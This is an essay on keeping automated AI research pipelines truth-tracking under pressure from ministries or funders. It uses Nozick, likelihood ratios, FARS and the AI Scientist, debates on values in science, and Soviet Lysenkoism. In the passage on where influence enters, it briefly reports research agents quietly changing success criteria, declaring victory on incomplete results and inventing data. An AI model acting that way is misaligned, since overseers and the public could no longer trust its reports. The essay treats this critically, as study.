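# Keeping automated research truthful under political and institutional pressure

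## What truth-tracking means for an automated research pipeline

An automated research pipeline is a chain of AI systems that carries research from a question to a reviewed report with little human work in between. Suppose a labour ministry uses one to find out whether its flagship programme, a training scheme for people long out of work, actually gets them into jobs. The pipeline searches the earlier studies, settles on a hypothesis, analyses the employment records and writes a report, which a second AI system reviews. The verdict comes back: the programme works. The ministry had hoped for exactly that. It had also paid for the pipeline, picked the models and written their instructions, which makes it the principal, meaning whoever has the power to direct the pipeline. (Elsewhere the principal may be a private funder, or the company that built the model.)

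A research process is truth-tracking if its conclusions would have been different had the facts been different. Governments and companies have long pressed human researchers for welcome answers. Automation changes how they can apply that pressure more than why they apply it. An instruction written once can reach every step of every study, and there is no junior analyst who might object, resign or talk to a journalist. So when a report concludes that a programme worked, an outsider needs to know whether the conclusion would have been different if the programme had failed, and rereading the report can't settle that.

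### Nozick's two conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed truth-tracking in 1981 as an account of knowledge. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. But a belief can meet these conditions and still be true only by luck. For example, someone might look at a stopped clock that shows three when it happens to be three. Her belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually reliable, but she would still have believed it was three if she had looked at half past four. The teaching site Philosophy A Level uses this case to explain Nozick's account. He replaced justification with two conditions on how a belief responds to the facts: if the claim were false, the person would not believe it (sensitivity), and if it were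 true, she would (adherence).

Nozick's conditions for tracking the truth apply to a pipeline if we replace "believe" with "report". A pipeline tracks the truth about whether a programme works if it would not report that the programme worked if it didn't (sensitivity), and would report that it worked if it did (adherence). Both conditions are needed because a pipeline that never reports success satisfies sensitivity without looking at any data, and one that always reports success satisfies adherence the same way.

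Philosophers have raised many objections to Nozick, including thirteen counterexamples in Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction*. Most of the dispute is about whether knowledge consists in tracking, which nobody checking a ministry's pipeline has to settle. But one odd consequence of Nozick's analysis does matter for the pipeline. Someone can know "p and q" without knowing q, as Wolff (1998) points out in *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's book of the same name. Suppose the report claims that the programme raised employment and that it took no jobs from workers outside it. If the employment claim is the shakier half, the joint claim would most likely be false because that half was false, and the pipeline would detect that. But the pipeline may never have checked the other half. The joint claim would then track the truth while that half did not, so an auditor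 has to check each claim separately.

### The same idea as a ratio

Real pipelines make mistakes even when nobody leans on them, so "would" and "would not" are too strict. A softer version uses probabilities. Take how often the pipeline reports h when h is true, and divide by how often it reports h when h is false:

P(report h | h) / P(report h | not h)

The vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call this ratio a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds a reader gave h before seeing the report by the ratio gives the odds the reader should give it afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the ministry would have paid for a report that provides no evidence about h.

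Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest pipeline reports success with probability 0.80 if the programme works and 0.05 if it does not. A success report is then 16 times as likely if the programme works, so a reader who began at even odds would now put the probability that it works at 94%. Now suppose the ministry steers the pipeline, pushing its conclusion towards the preferred one independently of the evidence, so that it reports success with probability 0.90 if the programme works and 0.60 if it does not. A success report is now only 1.5 times as likely if the programme works, and the same reader would reach only 60%.

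| | Honest pipeline | Steered pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "works" when the programme works | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Reports "works" when it does not | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ratio for a report of "works" | 16 | 1.5 |
| Reader's belief after "works", starting from 50% | 94% | 60% |
| Reader's belief after "does not work", starting from 50% | 17% | 20% |

The bottom row assumes that the pipeline always gives one verdict or the other. Steering then ruins the welcome report's value as evidence but barely reduces that of the unwelcome one. If the ministry's steered pipeline concludes that the scheme failed, the reader should take that nearly as seriously as the same finding from an unsteered pipeline.

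The steered pipeline can still be right most of the time. When the programme works, it reports so 90% of the time, more often than the honest pipeline does. Imagine a hundred programmes of which 95 work. The steered pipeline gives the right verdict on about 87 and the honest one on about 81, while a machine that always prints "works" without opening a file is right about 95. Ranking the three by correct answers therefore reverses their order by how well they track the truth. The honest pipeline catches nearly all of the five failures, and the steered one catches two. The steered pipeline is right largely because it tends to report "works" whether or not the programme does, and most of these programmes do. Since a single report comes from only one state of the world, nobody can work out the ratio from it.

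### Reproducible, sincere or neutral

Reproducibility is easier to check than truth-tracking, but a reproducible result can still be misleading. Machines can now test reproducibility easily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to rerun a published paper's code on its data to see whether the same results come out. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But suppose the ministry's pipeline tried forty definitions of "in work" and kept the one that made the scheme look best. Anyone who reran the final code would get the same flattering figure, even if the scheme were useless.

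Sincerity fails as a standard for a different reason, which is that a sincere system can be wrong. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system "honest" if it says only what it believes, and "truthful" if it says only what is true. A model whose knowledge of job training comes entirely from the ministry's own publications believes that the scheme works and says so, and a perfect lie detector would find nothing. The paper also describes a worse possibility, "strategic delusion", in which training rewards falsehoods but penalises lying, and so gives the system an incentive to believe the falsehoods. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer truthfulness as the standard for AI statements. Even truthfulness falls a little short as a standard for a research process, because a process can produce a true statement by chance, as a stopped clock sometimes shows the right time.

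A politically neutral pipeline doesn't necessarily track the truth. If it is instructed to be balanced on anything the parties dispute, it will write that the evidence on the training scheme is mixed. Nobody could accuse it of taking sides, but it would write the same thing whether or not the scheme worked, so its ratio is 1. It is just as common for a report to track the truth and help one side. A good evaluation of a government's flagship policy will usually give somebody a political argument, which doesn't make the evaluation any worse.

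### Where influence can enter

Two working systems show where decisions occur in an automated research pipeline, and a principal could apply pressure at any of those points. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma. Both systems do research on machine learning, and neither group reports any steering.

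The first is the choice of question. Analemma gave FARS nine starting topics and let it go beyond them. Of its 166 papers, 94 fell outside those topics, but all 94 were still about AI and addressed questions that needed no human annotators. The ministry could ask whether its scheme raises employment after six months, or whether it does more good than giving participants the money. A pipeline may track the truth perfectly on the first question while nobody ever asks the second, which is more awkward for the ministry.

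The pipeline next reads the literature. In FARS, a lead agent searches open-access papers and code repositories and condenses them into summaries and a survey of the field, which forms the basis for the research proposal. If the search leaves out the three evaluations that found no effect, every later step will omit them too, without any intent to mislead. At the hypothesis stage, the AI Scientist discards any idea too close to existing literature, which is sensible if the aim is novelty. In policy research, the same filter would reject a proposal to repeat the one favourable study and see whether its result holds up.

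The experiment and analysis stages leave the most room for bias. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there were no effect, and many fields treat a value below 0.05 as a finding. Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices an analyst can defensibly make in more than one way, such as which outcome to measure, whom to leave out and what to control for. Together, these make the invented 0.60 look plausible. If a programme is useless, a single test for benefit at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of falsely showing that it works. With eighteen independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 60% (1 − 0.95^18). Tests on the same employment records overlap, so in practice it would take more than eighteen to reach 60%, but a pipeline can easily run more.

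The AI Scientist has a search rule that could go wrong in just this way. It carries the best-performing version of an experiment forward from each stage to the next. In machine learning that is ordinary engineering. If "performance" meant the size of the ministry's effect, it would be a machine for finding flattering analyses. Tang and colleagues worried about a related problem, that an agent which both runs the experiments and reports on them can quietly change the success criteria or declare victory on incomplete results. In FARS a planning agent therefore writes out the experiments beforehand as a fixed list, and separate software feeds them to the experimenting agent one at a time. (Agents under pressure to finish also invent data outright, as Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, found.)

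The next step is deciding what to report. In FARS, an analysis agent decides which claims the evidence supports before a writing agent starts drafting, and a clear negative result can become its own paper. With the AI Scientist, people did some of the selection. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. They chose the three based on topic, working code and formatting, but people making that choice at a ministry might use other criteria.

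Automated review should catch errors from earlier stages of the pipeline, but it is weaker than its headline accuracy suggests. Yamada and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%, the same as human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at another conference. But the Automated Reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the humans, and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for the humans. A human acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a paper is acceptable by about 2.8, and a machine acceptance by about 1.6. "Acceptable" here means only that a conference committee accepted the paper, which doesn't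 establish that its findings are true.

The last stage is release. Analemma put every completed FARS paper on a public page, including the weak ones, and sent a small subset to a preprint archive after a human integrity check. A ministry, by contrast, can withhold a report it dislikes, and readers who see only the released reports cannot tell how many were withheld.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

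Yang and colleagues report that FARS finished 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, with no human intervention, at an average cost of $1,040 each. Tang and colleagues report that the full run produced 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000. Volunteer experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, scoring them from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance at a leading conference. The mean score was 3.17, and no review gave a score above 6. Reviewers flagged integrity problems, such as unverifiable results or citations to nonexistent papers, in 39 of the 140.

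The work inside the leading AI companies is less theatrical and probably matters more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. It also announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents were completing without help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference (running a finished model).

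Anthropic measures something a bit different, the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives that share as 26%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it was under 1% in February and reached 26% by August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and ran entirely on its own in none of it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude rated them. This resembles the ministry's situation on a small scale, because a developer's model is assessing a matter in which the developer has an interest.

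All these figures come from research on AI, where code runs in minutes and benchmarks give quick results. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades research systems from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI does routine work without people. It places current end-to-end systems, including the AI Scientist, at L2, where AI executes and people verify. Automation lags further in medicine and the social sciences, including research on job training, because evidence there is slow to arrive and hard to check. Even at OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what the agents write. People who work for the principal still set the research priorities there, judge which results to pursue and decide which systems to deploy.

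## When direction from outside becomes corruption

Someone sets the priorities for every research pipeline, so a principal's direction alone is no reason to distrust its reports. A labour ministry that asks whether its training scheme works is doing its job. It is harder to say what more the ministry would have to do to corrupt the research. Scientists and philosophers have argued over related questions since the 1930s, starting with whether anyone outside science should direct it at all.

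### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's jigsaw

The physicist J. D. Bernal thought that society should direct science on a large scale. His essay *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938) began from the fact that science gives people the means to satisfy their material needs. By that standard the science of the 1930s was doing badly. He soon followed the essay with a book of the same name. According to a review of the book, also headed *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal traced the inefficiency of science to the inefficiency of the social system, which kept prices high when it could have fed everyone. He contrasted the haphazard research of Western Europe with the planned and adequately funded research of the Soviet Union, and he wanted a complete reorganisation. On this view, whoever can pay already directs unplanned science, and a plan would at least point research at things people need.

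In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that central planning would bring science nearly to a halt. He compared scientists to a team putting together a giant jigsaw as fast as possible. If the helpers split the pieces equally and work alone, each will have few pieces that fit together. But if they work in sight of one another, each can see what the latest piece makes possible, and whoever is best placed takes the next step. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the team to what one person could do. Polanyi thought published results guide scientists as prices guide traders in a market.

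Polanyi also thought that a planner cannot aim at useful discoveries, because nobody can foresee which ones will be useful. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi wrote, though he made an exception for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to public tasks.

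Neither argument applies much to the ministry's case. Polanyi's is about speed, since a jigsaw team under a bad supervisor finishes late but the pieces it has placed still fit. He was also defending pure science, which, as Márta Fehér explains, he took to seek truth for its own sake, while applied science seeks useful knowledge. A question about job training is applied. Bernal's argument is about usefulness and offers no protection against a planner who favours a particular answer. The Soviet system Bernal admired stopped genetics research for twenty-five years, by Polanyi's count, while it promoted Trofim Lysenko's theories.

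Polanyi's self-governing scientists are also subject to direction. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing implausibly large energies to a metal wire. Other physicists could find no fault in the experiments, yet none believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi approved. They disbelieved it because it clashed with a great deal of other evidence, though they may seem to have been imposing their profession's preferred answer. A ministry's hopes for its scheme, by contrast, are not evidence. Whether an influence on a conclusion comes from evidence or from wanting something to be true therefore matters more than who exerts it.

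### How much evidence is enough

What people want has one proper place inside research, which makes the line between direction and corruption harder to draw. Evidence is never complete, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. The risk of making either mistake is called inductive risk. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas compares an emergency room with a court. The emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. The court tries hard not to convict the innocent and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

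A little decision theory makes this exact. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a chemical causes cancer. Clearing the chemical risks a missed danger, which costs M, and restricting it risks a false alarm, which costs F. The expected cost of clearing it is pM and that of restricting it is (1 − p)F, so restricting costs less when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a regulator thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should restrict a chemical once p, the probability that the chemical is dangerous, passes 10%. A manufacturer who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed danger should favor restriction only once p passes 80%. If p is 30%, they will make opposite decisions even though they agree completely about the evidence.

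Values also influence research before anyone can calculate a p-value. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-read the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. If a pathologist calls too few borderline cases tumours, dioxin looks safer than it is, while calling too many leads to needless regulation. Opponents of strict limits used an industry-sponsored reading of the slides to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

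Douglas concludes that values may help decide how much evidence to require, but "Values cannot act in place of evidence". A pathologist reading slides from a dioxin study may reasonably lean towards "tumour" when a slide is unclear because she thinks cancer is worse than overregulation, but she must not ignore a clear slide because she would like dioxin to be harmless.

Scientists still make value judgements if they report p and let others choose the threshold. As Douglas argues, p is itself an estimate, and someone must judge whether it is good enough. Studies of rare cancers, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are wrong at a rate nobody knows well. Reporting p still helps, because a reader who sees "30%" instead of only "safe" can apply her own threshold rather than accept somebody else's.

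Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, raises a more worrying objection, that anyone who lets values into the justification of hypotheses must also accept funder bias as legitimate. A manufacturer could describe its wish for a favourable verdict as concern about false alarms. But as evidence accumulates, a manufacturer that sincerely sets its threshold at 80% will accept an unfavourable verdict at 95%, whereas one that just wants to keep selling will raise its threshold to 99%. So a principal should state its threshold before it sees the results, and it should be willing to apply the same one to a competitor's product. Hilligardt (2022), in *Looking beyond values*, makes a related point, that interests differ from values and need managing separately. Weighing two errors means asking how bad each would be for everyone affected, and a company with a stake in one verdict isn't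 doing that.

### Conventions and critics

Torsten Wilholt took up the same difficulty in *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), with industry studies of bisphenol A among his examples. Bisphenol A is an ingredient of plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Scientists had known this since the 1930s, when they identified the effect in rats while looking for cheap synthetic hormones (European Environment Agency, *Bisphenol A*). Yet some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. According to de Melo-Martín's *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (2024), some of these studies included a group of rats that received DES, a drug well known to act like oestrogen, and those rats showed no effect either. The researchers should have realised from this that they had the wrong rats, but their publications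 didn't mention the DES group.

The companies might say that they were merely less worried than others about missing a danger. In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Ohnesorge sets out Wilholt's answer, which starts from scientists' need to rely on one another's results. Evidence can't determine the right balance between false positives and false negatives, but researchers can trust each other only if they strike roughly the same balance. A field therefore settles on conventions, much as drivers settle on a side of the road. Wilholt defines bias as a breach of those conventions, written or unwritten, that makes a preferred result more likely.

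This explains what was wrong with the rats, but Ohnesorge points out that the conventions may themselves suit industry. Companies test new drugs on people in three phases, and by one estimate they leave 95% of phase 1 results unpublished, which breaks no convention. Publishing all of them would help later trials detect harms without making those trials worse at detecting benefits, so the convention is a bad one. An automated pipeline that followed every rule of its field would have the same problem.

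In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Helen Longino relies on critics to find such flaws. She says criticism works only in a community that has recognised places for it, changes its views in response, shares public standards and grants its members "tempered equality of intellectual authority" (roughly, rank alone doesn't settle an argument). Even there, critics will miss an assumption that everybody shares, and it may look stronger for having survived so much scrutiny.

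Bennett Holman's *What, Me Worry?* (2021) gives an example from the study of langur monkeys. The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy had explained that a male who takes over a troop kills its infants because their mothers then become fertile again sooner. Later, under the influence of the feminist movement, she began to ask why the females put up with it. That question led to a possible explanation for why pregnant langurs mate with males from outside the troop, which had seemed a pointless risk. The earlier explanation covered only the males, though it wasn't false. Anyone who builds a pipeline in which copies of one model write and review papers should worry about such gaps, since the reviewer will probably share the author's blind spots.

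In *The new demarcation problem* (2022), Holman and Wilholt describe the general difficulty as telling legitimate influences of values on science from illegitimate ones. The old demarcation problem was telling science from pseudoscience. They offer a framework for judging solutions but no solution of their own. In a talk with the same title, Holman says the old ideal of value-free science was meant to secure three things: that scientists pursue the truth, that people with other purposes can use their results, and that the public has good reason to accept them. He argues that no current proposal secures all three.

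Primodos was a hormonal pregnancy test that some people suspected of causing birth defects. British regulators tried to consider values while keeping their analysis sound and usable, and when the government declassified the records fifty years later, people suspected a cover-up. In *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, Resnik and Elliott (2023) doubt that anyone will find a single test that separates acceptable from unacceptable influences of values in every case, because science varies too much in kind and quality. They may well be right, but steering by a principal is only one of the ways research can go wrong, and this narrower problem may have a simpler test.

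### The question but not the answer

Defenders of directed research often say that a principal may choose the question but not the answer. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Evidence cannot choose research questions, so people have to.
2. A principal that pays for research, or has to act on it, has a fair claim to be one of those people.
3. Choosing a question leaves its answer open.
4. A principal's wish for an answer is no evidence that the answer is true.

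If all four conditions hold, the ministry does nothing wrong by choosing the question, but it spoils the report if it then influences the answer.

People have to choose the research questions. There are endless truths to find, and Longino notes that truth alone is not a sufficient guide to which ones a researcher should look for. Automation doesn't change this. As Leonhard Dobusch writes in *Science Was and Can Never Be Value-Free* (governance across borders, 2026), an algorithm can rank research opportunities by whatever criteria it receives, but someone has to pick the criteria.

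Whether the principal should choose the research problems is more open to dispute. Polanyi would leave the choice to scientists because they know best which problems are ripe. But De Melo-Martín points out that scientists have no special authority on ethical and political matters, and that nobody elected them. That favours an elected government over a panel of professors when the question is what the public needs to know. It gives much less support to a private company, whose claim seems to extend only to how its own money is spent.

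Wanting a conclusion to be true isn't evidence for it, though it can sometimes hint at evidence. If a company is keen to announce that its drug works because private tests went well, an outsider who notices the enthusiasm learns something about the tests. Once she has the test results along with the other evidence, she learns nothing more from the enthusiasm.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that choosing a question leaves its answer open. This holds for a single question, since an honest pipeline can still give an unwelcome answer, but it fails for a whole agenda. Suppose there are twenty things worth knowing about the scheme, ten of them flattering, and officials can guess fairly well which ones. They commission only the ten flattering studies. Every report is accurate, but the public comes to believe that the scheme has no faults. *What, Me Worry?* describes companies doing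 this when they fund commercially useful research and steer money away from research that could reveal damaging facts. Holman grants that no research agenda is uniquely correct, but thinks that some are plainly harmful, such as the tobacco industry's funding of research that questioned the link between smoking and cancer.

The slogan should therefore add that a principal may choose its own questions only as long as others can still ask the ones it left out. Cheap automated research could help them do so. FARS cost roughly a thousand dollars a paper to run, and at that price a trade union or a newspaper could commission the ten missing studies, provided that the ministry let it see the employment records. But automation could also make those questions less likely to be asked. Dobusch cites a warning by Michael Hochberg and Peter Thrall that AI might reorganise research around the incentives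 of funders, publishers and the companies that supply the technology. If so, there would be many more studies, but hardly anyone would have a reason to ask the awkward questions.

### Reversing the preference

A principal steers research when it moves the conclusion towards the one it prefers, independently of the evidence. So a ministry isn't steering if it changes the conclusion by giving its pipeline new records.

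The fault in a steered pipeline is that its verdict depends on what the ministry hopes for. Such a pipeline can be right more often than an honest one, as the example of the hundred programmes showed. Defining the fault by its effect on accuracy may seem simpler, but it would miss these cases. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* takes a similar approach when it calls reasoning biased if outside factors make its conclusion less likely to be true.

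The definition suggests a test: hold the evidence fixed, reverse the principal's preference, and ask whether the conclusion changes. Imagine that a new minister wants to scrap the training scheme and would be delighted to hear that it failed. Given the same employment records, would the pipeline still report that it works? A model's output varies from run to run, so the useful comparison is between two probabilities:

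P(report h | E, principal prefers h) − P(report h | E, principal prefers not h)

Suppose two ministers have a pipeline assess the same scheme from the same records, and only one of them wants it to succeed. If the pipeline reports success in 70% of runs for that minister and 20% for the other, the records can't explain the gap of 50 percentage points. The ministers must also agree on how serious each kind of error would be. Otherwise the test can't separate a preference for an answer from a legitimate difference over how much evidence is enough.

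A gap is strong evidence of steering, but its absence proves less. A pipeline that always answers "mixed" will show no gap, nor will one that picks its verdict at random, though neither bases its verdict on the evidence. A gap may also fail to appear when the preference is in the model itself. If a developer trained the model to favour the scheme, telling it that a new minister opposes the scheme reverses the instruction but not the training.

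The test fails most seriously when the preference has already shaped which evidence exists. Suppose the ministry never kept records on people who dropped out of the scheme. Both ministers' pipelines would use the same records, which make the scheme look better than it was, and both would report that it works. The unpublished phase 1 trials create the same problem, since analysts can't take account of results they never see, whatever their preference. The remedy is to start the test earlier, by keeping the facts about the world fixed and imagining that the preference was reversed before anyone collected data. A company that hoped to find harm in bisphenol A would surely not have chosen rats that barely respond to oestrogen. This is a judgement, though, since nobody can go back and run the other study.

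### Five hard cases

Suppose a government spends heavily on a programme and orders it to find treatments for cancer. Polanyi would expect waste, because the crucial discovery may come from a field the programme doesn't fund. Waste is a reason to spend the money differently, but it isn't steering, and wanting a cure doesn't corrupt the search for one. Now suppose the managers lose their budget unless some drug succeeds by a deadline. The programme has started to steer if managers with nothing to lose would have reported the same trial data less favourably.

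A regulator can demand caution without steering the findings. A less cautious successor might reach a different verdict on the same evidence, but the difference may come entirely from the threshold. If the threshold stays at 10% and an official who hopes to restrict dioxin is replaced by one who hopes to clear it, the pathologists should still count the same number of tumours. The regulator's wording matters too. *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott* discusses a distinction between accepting a hypothesis as a basis for policy and believing that it is true. At p = 30%, a cautious regulator can say that it will treat the chemical as dangerous, but it would mislead people if it said that science had shown the danger. Who chose the 10% is still a political question. De Melo-Martín considers the choice legitimate if the procedure behind it took account of the various people affected, which can't be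 tested by reversing an official's preference.

Suppose a funder rejects any proposal containing a word on its banned list, and the list includes "sex". A training scheme raises men's employment by eight percentage points and lowers women's by two. With equal numbers of men and women, a pipeline that is not allowed to separate them will report a gain of three points, which is accurate but hides the harm to women. The analysis might come out the same if the funder wanted the opposite result, because nobody recorded the participants' sex. It is more revealing to ask whether a funder with opposite hopes would have banned different words. If so, the list steers research by limiting the available evidence. In an automated pipeline, the list could also filter the literature search, removing earlier studies even from projects whose proposals never used the banned words.

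A company that studies its own product has an interest in the result, but that interest doesn't always conflict with reporting the truth. *What, Me Worry?* mentions the research that oil companies fund to help them explore for oil. An oil company hopes to hear that there is oil under a field, but it doesn't want to drill there because of a false report, so it has a strong reason to keep its geologists honest. Drug companies are in much the same position when they decide which compounds to develop. But when the report goes to a regulator who can keep a product off the market, the company gains from a favourable report whether or not it is true. One can ask whether the company would have run and published the same study if the product had belonged to a competitor.

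The last case is a law that requires AI models to be "truth-seeking". Taken literally, it requires what a research pipeline should have anyway, but its effect depends on how it is enforced. An agency could check whether a model's conclusions follow the evidence and stay the same regardless of who benefits. Or it could draw up a list of true answers and penalise models that depart from it. Developers would then train their models to match the list, and the models would reproduce any mistakes in it. One test of such a law is whether enforcers appointed by the opposing party would penalise different answers on the same evidence. If they would, the law lets whoever holds office steer every model it covers.

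## How Soviet genetics was corrupted and Soviet physics largely spared

The Soviet state imposed official answers on biology, as an agency with a list of true answers could do to AI models. In August 1948 it made the doctrines of an agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, the official theory of heredity and banned the teaching of genetics. Lysenko believed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings, so that a breeder can "retrain" a winter wheat into a spring one. Geneticists held that heredity depends on genes, which a plant passes on regardless of how its surroundings have affected it. They were right, and ordinary field trials could have settled the practical questions in the 1930s. But by the time of the ban, Lysenko and his patrons had spent almost twenty years getting rid of the ways anyone could have proved him wrong.

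### Promises that outran the trials

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its leader, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about fifty countries and hoped to end hunger with them. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* (Harper, 2017) reports that Vavilov's network had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers when the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925. Then Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms, agriculture fell into crisis, and officials began to demand quick results.

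Lysenko offered the Soviet government vernalization. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, and hard frosts often kill it. A farmer who moistens and chills the seed first can sow it in spring instead. Botanists had known about this effect since the nineteenth century, but they had not found that it raised yields. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that in November 1929 four Soviet experts called the method promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government ordered farms to start in 1931 anyway, without waiting for test results. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new variety, and Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. Because harvests come once a year and vary with the weather, he could get credit for one promise and make the next before any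 trial had produced evidence against him.

Lysenko then relied heavily on questionnaires in which collective farms reported how their vernalized crops had done. The farm chairmen who answered them had orders to use the method and every reason to report a gain, the same pressure that leads people to falsify official statistics. The questionnaires also lacked the safeguards of a controlled experiment, in which treated and untreated seed grow side by side on randomly assigned plots and someone with no stake in the result weighs the grain.

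Suppose, with invented numbers, that chairmen report a gain 90% of the time if vernalization helps and 80% of the time if it doesn't. One such report is only 1.125 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. A hundred independent reports of a gain would still be overwhelming evidence, because the ratios multiply and 1.125^100 is about 130,000. But reports from chairmen who fear the same district office aren't independent. If they all write what the office wants to read, the other 99 reports add no evidence to the first.

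Lysenko rejected statistics, although he could have learned the subject from his first supervisor, Nikolai Derevitskii, who specialised in the statistics of farming. He also rejected control groups, according to *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* (2025), an article that compares American health policy with Lysenkoism. *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021) describes how he claimed to have turned a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat in an experiment with two samples, one of which died. Critics objected that only controlled experiments on genetically pure plants would give a repeatable result. The surviving plant might have come from a stray seed or an accidental cross, and without a control group nobody could tell how often such a plant would turn up by chance.

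Even so, by 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could even do harm by making seeds less likely to germinate. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who had begun his policy of terror. Blaming enemies was perhaps the most damaging step, because once officials saw a failed crop as a sign of sabotage, more failures only strengthened the case against the critics, and no harvest could count against the method.

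### Posts, journals and prisons

Lysenko meanwhile gained control of the institutions where scientists judged work like his, as deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017) describe in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*. He acquired his own periodical, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*, in 1932. He became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1938 and joined the ruling council of the USSR Academy of Sciences a year later. He gave key posts to his supporters, and his theory began to enter textbooks. Outsiders could once have taken a result's publication, or its author's promotion, as some evidence that the result was sound. Both became much weaker evidence when the editor and the director owed their jobs to Lysenko.

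Open debate lasted longer than is usually assumed. Geneticists attacked Lysenko's experiments at week-long public discussions in December 1936 and October 1939, and after the first, the agricultural academy gave genetics more money. But they lost their foreign audience. The International Genetics Congress was due to meet in Moscow in 1937, where biologists with nothing to fear from Stalin would have heard Lysenko's claims, but the Politburo, the party's highest body, postponed it. The congress met in Edinburgh in 1939 without its president, Vavilov, whose chair on the platform was left empty.

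The police were arresting biologists by then. Borinskaya and colleagues count 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members who were shot on false charges between 1936 and 1938, and say that nobody has exact figures for geneticists and agronomists as a whole. In 1937 the authorities closed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics, and later shot its director, Solomon Levit. The purges also killed all three of Lysenko's mentors, so siding with him was no protection.

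Vavilov had helped Lysenko early on. He admired Lysenko's plant physiology and doubted his genetics from the start, but hesitated to criticise it publicly. Roll-Hansen (2013) thinks he still hoped that proper experiments would convince the politicians. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isaak Prezent, a philosopher, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making it look as if the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At least ten other leading researchers from his plant institute were shot or died in prison, twelve more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 lost their jobs. Lysenko took over Vavilov's other institute. These losses removed the only rival organisation with the seeds, land and staff to grow Lysenko's wheat again and publish the results.

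### The session of August 1948

After the war the surviving geneticists asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko in print, and biologists in Moscow criticised him at conferences in the winter of 1947–48. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section and the son of one of Stalin's closest colleagues, told party lecturers that Lysenko had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches. Lysenko secretly listened in, then wrote to Stalin to complain and separately offered to resign. *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998) describes how Stalin took Lysenko's side, Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, and the Politburo let Lysenko present a report on the state of Soviet biology, which Stalin edited.

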